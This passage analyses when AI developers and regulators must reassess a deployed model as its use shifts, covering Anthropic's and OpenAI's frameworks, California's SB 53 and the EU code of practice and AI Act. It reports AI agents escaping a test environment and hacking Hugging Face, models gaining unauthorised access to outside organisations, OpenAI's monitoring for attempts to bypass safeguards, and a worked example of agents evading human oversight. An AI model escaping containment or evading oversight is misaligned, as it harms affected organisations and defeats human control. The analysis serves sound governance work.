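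Section 3.2 of the policy also applies to use inside the company. It requires Anthropic to maintain the safeguards that a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. If a report counted human code review as a safeguard and employees gradually stopped reading most of the code, that would be such a departure. This could easily happen without anyone deciding on it, because Anthropic's employees already hand so much work to agents. Anthropic would generally disclose the change in a later Risk Report, though it should also make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

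The threshold for automated research also depends partly on how models are used. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Progress could double in speed because of a better model, or because researchers hand over more of their work to an existing one. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Growing use could therefore offset a slowdown elsewhere without crossing the threshold.

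If Anthropic crossed the threshold, any Risk Report that covered the models concerned and had significant redactions would need an external review. This requirement applies to the regular reports and doesn't create an extra report.

### What Anthropic's older policy measured

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. These rules dated from October 2024, and the changelog records no change to them before the policy was rewritten in February 2026.

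Effective compute combines the amount of computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both raises it fourfold. Like any measure of training, it can't reflect how people later use the model. The six-month rule counted improvements to the model. On a plain reading, a model that Anthropic didn't improve would never have needed another assessment, however much its use changed.

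The current policy is better suited to context drift than the old one because its scheduled reassessments continue even when the model stays the same.

The old rules also show why developers may resist more frequent reviews. The interval between reviews was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it once completed its evaluations three days late, and that it extended the interval partly to avoid rushed work. According to the same page, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Frequent scheduled reviews can therefore detect a shift sooner but assess it less well. Developers could keep the full review infrequent and add a smaller check whenever use changes by more than a set amount.

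### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold whose risks aren't covered by an existing Safeguards Report. This report describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Test results go in a separate Capabilities Report. The *Preparedness Framework* does not schedule regular reviews of released models.

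For a model already in use, the most relevant trigger is a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes either report no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

The narrower reading, in which the clause doesn't cover context drift, seems more natural because the section begins with "any new or updated deployment", and a change in customers' habits doesn't update the deployment. One could argue for a broader reading, since in ordinary English the conditions in which a model is deployed include who uses it and how closely they watch it, and OpenAI doesn't present its examples as a complete list. If a Safeguards Report relies on human oversight and most users have switched to automatic approval, the report no longer describes how the model is used.

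The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, makes the final decision in unclear cases. It could adopt the wider reading without changing the text, but someone would have to bring the case to it first. Section 3.2 does not make anyone responsible for comparing current use with the assumptions in the reports.

Even under the wider reading, the deployment must also have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and extra users don't make a model better at designing weapons. The threshold for AI self-improvement is a partial exception because OpenAI defines its "High" level by the model's impact, which must be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That impact depends on how much work researchers hand over as well as on what the model can do.

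The framework covers an incremental update or a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, only if its capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. This makes sense for risks that depend on maximum capability. But developers often distil a model to make it cheaper to run, and the cheaper model may then do far more unsupervised work than the original and cause more harm in total.

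Section 4.2 is more flexible. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A change in use can therefore trigger a review if it makes a safeguard fail. For example, a filter built for short chats might miss dangerous requests that users spread over hours of agent work. The review covers safeguards and does not automatically include new tests of the model. It also comes only after a safeguard has visibly started to fail, when some harm may already have occurred.

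OpenAI may also adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards (section 4.3). It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. A reassessment under this clause could therefore weaken protections, whereas Anthropic's closest equivalent could strengthen them. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

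### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California law and as a public summary of its framework under the EU code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

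Section 4 of the newer document has the clearest reference in either company's frameworks to how a model is used. OpenAI will carry out a systemic risk assessment, and update the Model Report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. One example is that "the model’s use or integrations into OpenAI’s systems materially increase risk". The others are a material change in capabilities through further training and a serious incident.

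The phrase "into OpenAI's systems" probably applies only to "integrations", because "use into OpenAI's systems" is ungrammatical, though it might limit the whole example to what OpenAI does with the model in its own products. If it applies only to "integrations", "use" covers customers as well, and a large move from chat to unattended agents could require a new assessment even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The general rule would support the same result without the example, since customers' behaviour can undermine a justification as much as further training can.

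OpenAI applies this protective clause only to models subject to the EU AI Act. It also needs reasonable grounds for its belief, and the section doesn't specify how much use must change to provide them. The document lists monitoring after release among the sources for risk assessment, but names no measures of autonomy, permissions or supervision for staff to track.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. This schedule resembles Anthropic's, except that OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. In pure context drift, capabilities by definition stay the same, so the six-month check could end without an update even if a model's unattended use rose from 5% to 50%. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month,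 or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The exemption doesn't cancel the duty to act on reasonable grounds, so staff who already know that use has changed in a dangerous way still have to reassess. A scheduled check is supposed to find changes that nobody has noticed, but this one can stop after looking only at capabilities, so it may miss them.

OpenAI can also choose to run what it calls light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Because a change in use can alter the risk profile, these optional evaluations would be a low-effort first response when use changes.

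OpenAI thinks that tests before release are a poor way to deal with much of the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and other campaigns to distort people's behaviour. It believes that monitoring after release and other system-wide measures may work better. It calls its approach exploratory and has not yet described any risk tiers for this category, though it has for the others. A reassessment of this risk would have to begin with evidence about use, but OpenAI has not said how much manipulation, or what kind, would lead to one.

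### How OpenAI plans to change its rules

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of the *Preparedness Framework*. A month earlier, its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the new version is meant to bring safeguards together across training and deployment and take better account of the environments in which models operate.

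A framework that considered a model's environment could address affordances more directly than version 2 does. Under such a framework, a model with internet access and stored passwords might need a new assessment even if it had already passed its capability tests. It is still unclear whether this would apply to access that customers grant. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

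The changes OpenAI described in August mostly concerned its own research. It extended monitoring to more of the training and testing in which models use tools. OpenAI said its earlier efforts had focused on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing.

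The system looks for specific dangerous actions, such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is much faster than any periodic review, but each alert concerns one piece of activity, so a slow change in the mix of ordinary work would not trigger an alert if every individual action looked acceptable.

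OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller account of the company's safeguards and divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the post in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During training, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that the model behaves as intended, using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and from then on it relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring.

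OpenAI recognises that the same model becomes more dangerous when it has more access. But OpenAI decides when a model moves between stages, so its staff can plan for each move. Release to customers is the last stage, so if a hospital gave a model access to patient records a year after release, the model's safeguards would not change unless some other rule required it.

OpenAI's latest proposal for the whole industry is again based on capability. In an essay of 30 November, it argued that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI sees perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and, like training compute, does not change with use. OpenAI wants the criteria for the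 first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, but developers would apply them as models became more capable, and a decline in customers' monitoring would not trigger them.

### Other developers

Early frameworks from other large developers also focused on capability. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Meta's February 2025 framework used growing capabilities during development as a signal for further evaluations. That month, Amazon committed to re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities.

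Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, called for a check at least every six months on what fine-tuning and new tools had added to a model's abilities. This check reflects real use a little better, because people discover some of the most effective combinations of tools after release. It would still miss a change in how many people use those combinations without supervision. These companies may have changed their wording since, particularly because SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

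The table compares the clauses that can apply after release. "Use alone" means context drift.

| Developer and clause | Form | What sets it off | Does it respond to use alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Date | Three to six months since the last report | Yes, if the authors examine use |
| Anthropic, early analysis of a public model | Event | Release of a significantly more capable model | No |
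| Anthropic, early analysis of an internal model | Evidence | A finding that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Not to customers' use; possibly to staff use |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, section 3.2 | Event | A significant change in deployment conditions | Probably not |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, section 4.2 | Evidence | Signs that safeguards are failing | Only if the new use makes a safeguard fail visibly |
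| OpenAI, Model Report updates | Evidence | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Probably, for models under the EU AI Act |
| OpenAI, six-month check | Date | Six months | No update needed if capabilities are unchanged |
| OpenAI, light-touch evaluations | Event or evidence | An updated model, or reason to think the risk profile has changed | Possibly, but optional |
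| Google DeepMind (2024) | Threshold and date | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | No |
| Amazon (2025) | Event | A major update that could improve capabilities | No |
| Microsoft (2025) | Date | Six months | Only if it reveals new capabilities |

Under its calendar, Anthropic will eventually reassess every public model, but it may wait months after learning of a problem. OpenAI's evidence clause would require it to act when it learned of a problem, but OpenAI has no scheduled review that must look for changes in use. Adopting both rules would address much of each weakness, provided that the developer's regular reports included data on use.

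### What California's SB 53 adds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally requires parts of these frameworks. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also state which criteria trigger an update to the framework and how they decide that a model is "substantially modified".

The update criteria concern the framework itself, so a developer could revise its framework every month without retesting any model. OpenAI assesses its framework at least once a year and considers factors such as new laws, advances in capabilities, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention changes in how people use its models.

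The phrase "substantially modified" matters more for individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law lets each developer explain what counts as a substantial modification. A company could reasonably include further training, and perhaps new, powerful tools. But customers who give an unchanged model different work have not modified it, so even a broad definition would be unlikely to cover context drift.

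OpenAI's document does not use the phrase. OpenAI treats its Model Reports as the transparency reports that California requires, but it limits the conditions for updating them to models under the EU AI Act. The document doesn't specify how large a change must be before OpenAI publishes a new report for California's purposes. Anthropic addresses California's law, SB 53, in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

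California law is stricter about developers' own use of their models than about customers' use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule, but there is no equivalent requirement for customers' use. The summaries give the state a regular chance to notice that a company has begun to rely on its models in new ways.

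New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the closest equivalents to California's law in other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. If a state adopts California's test of substantial modification, developers there may have to write a new report when they release a new version of a model but, as in California, not when people start using the old version in a new way.

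### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its experiments, and no customer had used a released model in an unexpected way.

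The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* names public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds for the suit. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) likewise refers to a nuisance and to the ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Neither article mentions SB 53 or a duty to reassess a model after release. However, the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

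The suit could also affect promises to reassess models, because the state argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

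If the argument about deception succeeds, a voluntary framework could become easier to enforce. A developer that promised to reassess a model when deployment conditions changed, and then ignored such a change, might face a similar claim. But the ruling could also encourage companies to promise less, because a broken promise to review a model once unattended use passes 10% is much easier to prove than a misjudgment about whether a report was still "reasonably applicable".

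## What does the EU code of practice require when a general-purpose model is used differently?

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must update a model's risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. The code's examples include a material change in the model's use, so an update may be required even if the developer has changed nothing. This trigger covers context drift more clearly than anything in Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. But each company is the first to judge whether a change is material, and the scheduled six-month update can lapse while use is changing.

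### Who the code covers

The relevant rules are in the code's Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are meant to be the most advanced models on the EU market. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their number of users. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

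Signing the code is voluntary. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 of the Act and show in some other way that it does. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's use.

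The Act says companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised technical standards, so CSET slightly overstates the benefit when it writes that signatories receive this presumption. The practical benefit, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, is that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. If a signatory ignored a large change in use, the Commission could not fine it merely for breaching a voluntary code, but could treat the missing update as evidence that it had not complied with Article 55.

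### From assumptions about use to a new assessment

The update rule builds on the Model Report the company wrote before release, which records the company's assumptions about use (Measures 7.1 and 7.3) and the conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would fail (Measure 7.2). After release, the company monitors the model, partly to find out whether the report needs an update (Measure 3.5).

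Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds for an update. One is that a condition listed under Measure 7.2 has been met. Another is that the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially". The glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", so changes in how customers use the model count.

The code also covers integrations that customers build, whereas OpenAI's public version of this clause mentions only those into OpenAI's own systems.

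For an update, Measure 1.2 requires the company to go through the full process of identifying the systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they are not. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. If customers had moved from chat to agents, for example, the company could probably reuse its biological weapons tests and concentrate on risks that depend on autonomy.

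The new tests also have to match the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools (Appendix 3.2), so a company can't respond to a shift towards agents by rerunning its chat tests. The code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and outside evaluators normally have to carry out tests as well. The time and outside involvement required give companies a reason to conclude that a change in use is not material.

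### Would the company notice the change?

Measure 3.5 requires companies to gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. The list does not include use, although a company can hardly judge whether use has changed without data on it. Some of the suggested methods would help, such as privacy-preserving log analysis and searching public forums for patterns of use. Companies must take the suggested methods into account, but they do not have to use any of them.

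If a company runs its own product on its model, it must monitor the model within that product. OpenAI therefore has to monitor its models in Codex. No equivalent rule covers products that API customers build. The company must keep a detailed description of how other systems integrate its model, but only as far as it knows (Measure 10.1). Monitoring may therefore be weakest for businesses that build their own unattended agents.

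The code requires someone to be responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can satisfy the rule on monitoring by giving the role to an executive who does not also run research or products, and who therefore has less reason to overlook profitable but risky growth. But the role is to monitor the company's risk management as a whole, and the code does not specifically require anyone to compare current use with the assumptions in the Model Report.

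### How large a change is "material"?

The code does not define "materially" or set a percentage. In its report on responsibilities, the Commission interprets the code from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. The same methods suggest that a change in use is material if it could overturn the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, since the update is meant to protect that conclusion. A doubling of recipe requests would then be immaterial, but a much smaller increase in agents that control parts of a power grid could be material.

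On this reading, whether a change in use calls for reassessment depends on how wide a safety margin the company left. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as the level of human oversight and the number of users. A company with a wide margin could reasonably let use change more before it reassessed. But a company that never stated its margin in terms of use could claim after almost any change that the margin was wide enough.

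Companies can avoid this problem by writing a precise condition into the Model Report. If a company stated in its report that its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold once 3% of interactions involved unattended agents, reaching 3% would be a listed ground for an update, and nobody would need to argue about whether the change was material. However, the code does not require the conditions to be numerical or to concern use, and a precise condition makes it easier for the AI Office to prove that the company missed an update.

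The restriction to systemic risks excludes some changes in use. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale (Appendix 1.2.1). An agent that deletes one firm's files would not meet these criteria, but thousands of agents that evade human oversight might.

It is less clear whether the code covers emotional reliance on chatbots. Companies must consider public mental health, among other areas, and the code states that some risks grow with a model's reach. But the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the most advanced models, and emotional reliance may not be one of them, because people can become dependent on a fairly simple chatbot.

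### Deadlines for drift and for deliberate changes

When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. For context drift, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The code sets no maximum, and a company with poor monitoring gets more time because the period begins only when it becomes aware of those grounds.

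A practical reason for treating drift differently is that a company can delay a new feature until testing is complete, but it can't delay something its customers have already done. The code could still set a fixed deadline for reassessment, starting on the day the company notices the change. It has such deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days after the company learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A deadline for drift would have to be longer, because a new risk assessment takes much more time to write than a first report.

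The six-month update could make up for the missing deadline, but it applies only to a company's most capable models, and the company can skip it in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the company has already assessed.

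None of these exemptions requires use to have stayed the same. The omission seems deliberate, or at least it is hard to read such a requirement into the exemptions, because Measure 7.6 lists changes in use separately from changes in capabilities, propensities and affordances. As with OpenAI's six-month check, the company must still act on what it already knows, but it can skip the review that might have revealed a change in use.

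The code is still stricter than OpenAI's public summary, which lets OpenAI skip the update as long as the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model gained powerful tools but its capabilities stayed the same, the code's first exemption would not apply.

Another gap is that the six-month update applies only to the most capable models, so a cheaper model that does much of the automated work may never qualify. The glossary narrows this gap somewhat, since it generally counts widely used versions of a model as part of that model, but this would not help if the cheaper product were a separate model.

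### Does more autonomy change a model's affordances?

The first exemption does not apply if the model's affordances have changed, so it matters whether greater autonomy counts as a change in affordances. The glossary does not define affordances. Appendix 1.3.3 lists the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)", but under a heading that covers both affordances and "other systemic risk sources", and it does not identify which items are affordances.

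CSET gives the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance, which supports reading the term broadly. Measure 7.6 supports a narrower reading, since its examples of changes to affordances and the other model properties are all ones a developer usually controls (further training, additional tools and more computing power while the model runs), and it lists customers' use separately. The table shows how the wording might apply to different changes.

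| What customers do | Closest entry in Appendix 1.3.3 | Have affordances changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the model to company email or databases | Access to tools | Probably |
| Let it work for hours instead of minutes | Access to computational power | Possibly |
| Stop approving each action | Level of human oversight | Unclear |
| Give the same access to ten times as many staff | Number of users | Probably not |
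| Ask for medical advice instead of marketing copy | Perhaps inappropriate use | Probably not |

Even the first row is open to dispute. A company could argue that affordances are what its product makes available, whether or not customers use it. By that definition, if the API had supported tools since launch, a tenfold rise in customers connecting them would change the model's use but not its affordances. This argument fits the narrower reading, but it would let a company ignore much of the move to agents in its six-month check. The AI Office could settle the question with brief guidance.

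### What the new assessment would measure

A reassessment may also reach the same conclusion as before because companies define risk tiers by capability. Measure 4.1 requires this for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore stay in the same tier even if its customers remove all human supervision.

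Companies can choose whether to add propensities, risk estimates or other measures to their tiers, but they must estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4) and take those estimates into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The change in use should therefore appear in the analysis, but it may not affect the decision, because the company chooses its own criteria and could give most of the weight to capability.

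If the company found the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would require it to add safeguards and assess the risk again, and to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. If usage had shifted towards unattended agents, for instance, the company could require human approval before irreversible actions without affecting chat customers.

### Lighter tests and the yearly review

Measure 1.2 also requires quicker tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The code suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. If the results are worrying, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly.

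Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, could be a useful sign of a move to agents because people who use agents generate far more output than people who only chat, as the Codex figures showed. Total inference compute also rises when a product becomes more popular, so compute per customer would probably work better. "User access" is more ambiguous. It could mean the number of people who use a model, or the stages of its release, such as staff, selected testers and the public. Under the second reading, only the developer's own decisions would trigger a test. These are all suggestions, so a company could choose time and training compute and ignore the rest.

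Of the scheduled checks, the yearly review of the safety framework most clearly covers use. Under Measure 1.3, the company must consider how people use its models now and how it expects them to use the models over the next 12 months. The review is due even if no model's capabilities have changed. The company uses it to decide whether its processes are still adequate, so it need not run any new tests. But if the company discovered a large shift in use during the review, it would then be aware of the shift, and the "reasonable amount of time" for updating the Model Report would begin.

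A year is a long wait when use can shift within a month, as it did in some OpenAI departments. The forward look could help if a company used it to set conditions for the next Model Report. For example, if staff expected unattended use to triple, they could decide in advance how much of that growth the existing assessment would cover.

### When a customer modifies the model

A business that adapts somebody else's model can become responsible for the result under the AI Act. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the business becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the business doesn't know how much computing power the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is one third of 10^25 operations.

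If a model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a customer would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 operations to modify it before passing the test, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. A hospital that connected the model to patient records and let it run overnight would not pass the test through those changes, because they use no training compute.

The test is a reasonable way to decide who has made what amounts to a new model, but a change of use does not affect its result. The original developer remains responsible for the systemic risk and must still respond under Measure 7.6 if customers' integrations change materially. The developer may know little about the hospital's agent. The hospital knows how the agent works but does not have to update the Model Report, though it may have separate duties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

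### An example: API customers switch to unattended agents

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model in January. Its Model Report assumes that unattended agents will account for 0.5% of interactions, and its case for accepting the risk of losing control of the model relies heavily on people checking the model's work. The API has supported tools since launch. Over the next six months, customers steadily move work from chat to unattended agents, which grow to 5% of interactions.

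The harm rates are the same as in the earlier table, at 1 harmful act per million interactions in chat and 200 per million for unattended agents. A harmful act here is an attempt to evade human oversight, which bears directly on a systemic risk. The overall rate rises from 2.4 to about 11.4 per million.

Suppose the only condition in the report was that the case for accepting the risk would fail if human oversight declined "substantially". The company's logs record tool calls, but often not whether a person reviewed them. Staff who noticed the trend could point out that 95% of interactions were still chat or supervised coding. When the six-month update was due in July, the company could argue that it was exempt because it had added no tools. If it instead accepted in July that use had changed materially, and the assessment took three months, it would finish in October.

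Suppose the company had decided to accept at most 10 harmful acts per million. At the assumed rates, it would reach that limit when unattended agents made up about 4.3% of interactions, roughly five months after release. A condition set at 3% in the Model Report would be met after about three months and ten days. The company would then have around seven weeks before it reached the limit, enough for 20 business days of testing and a little time to add safeguards.

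If the company had caused the same shift by launching its own agent product, it would have had to complete the assessment beforehand. The harm is the same in each case, but the outcomes differ because of who made the change and how the company wrote its report.

### How the Commission has enforced the rules

The AI Office is the main outside check on a company's judgment, because it receives the full Model Report and the public often doesn't. Companies have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (Measure 10.2), a limit that CSET criticised for reducing public scrutiny. A published summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but it can leave out the assumptions about use and the conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would fail.

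The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) summarises its powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, usually after a formal dialogue. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. If the AI Office suspected drift, it could request a company's usage data and compare them with the assumptions in the company's Model Report.

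The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety and security, including how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This suggests that the AI Office is interested in the evidence needed to detect changes in use. The questions are not public, so it is unclear whether they cover changes over time.

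The most advanced cases concern the companies' own tests, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin could not independently verify. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. The Commission's questions included how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

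The question of changed use is closely related to the purpose of Measure 7.6, which lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for updating a Model Report. But an incident is far easier to identify than a gradual change in how customers use a model. The Commission does not appear to have publicly required any company to update a Model Report because of such a change.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. One dispute is whether the Act's research exemptions cover the incidents. Customers' use of a released model would not raise that question in the same way, so a case about usage drift could be legally simpler in that respect, though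 it might be harder to prove.

Proving it would also take staff. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting had supported expanding the safety unit to 100 and the whole team to 200. They also wanted a separate unit to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody at the office had that job. The European Commission says the AI Office is closely monitoring developments in agents and has included their evaluation in a call for outside technical help. Such evaluations could show how much riskier a model becomes when it works unattended, but the office would still need companies' data to know how many customers use the model that way.

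## When must a high-risk AI system be assessed again under the EU AI Act?

The company that supplies a high-risk AI system must assess it again after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the AI Act or alters its intended purpose. If customers start using an unchanged system differently, the company may have to update its risk analysis, but it usually doesn't have to repeat the formal assessment. The rules are weakest when people gradually start using a general tool for a high-risk task, because most of the relevant duties apply only to systems that already count as high-risk.

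The rules for high-risk systems cover what companies build on AI models, such as a program that sorts job applications, while the code of practice covers the models themselves. A provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, uses the system in its work.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, and EU product law requires an outside body to check that product, which might be a medical device, for example. A system is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The employment entry covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

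The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation (Article 3(12)). The same language model could therefore power a high-risk program that ranks applicants and another that corrects their spelling and is not high-risk. The definition does not mention how customers actually use the system.

Providers can claim an exemption for some Annex III systems, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment (Article 6(3)). According to *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. It never applies to a system that profiles people, and a program that ranks applicants by their CVs would normally do that.

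Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves. Among the Annex III areas, only biometrics can require an outside body. A recruitment system can therefore undergo a new conformity assessment without independent review, although the authorities can ask for the documents later.

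### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if its current deployer goes on using it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

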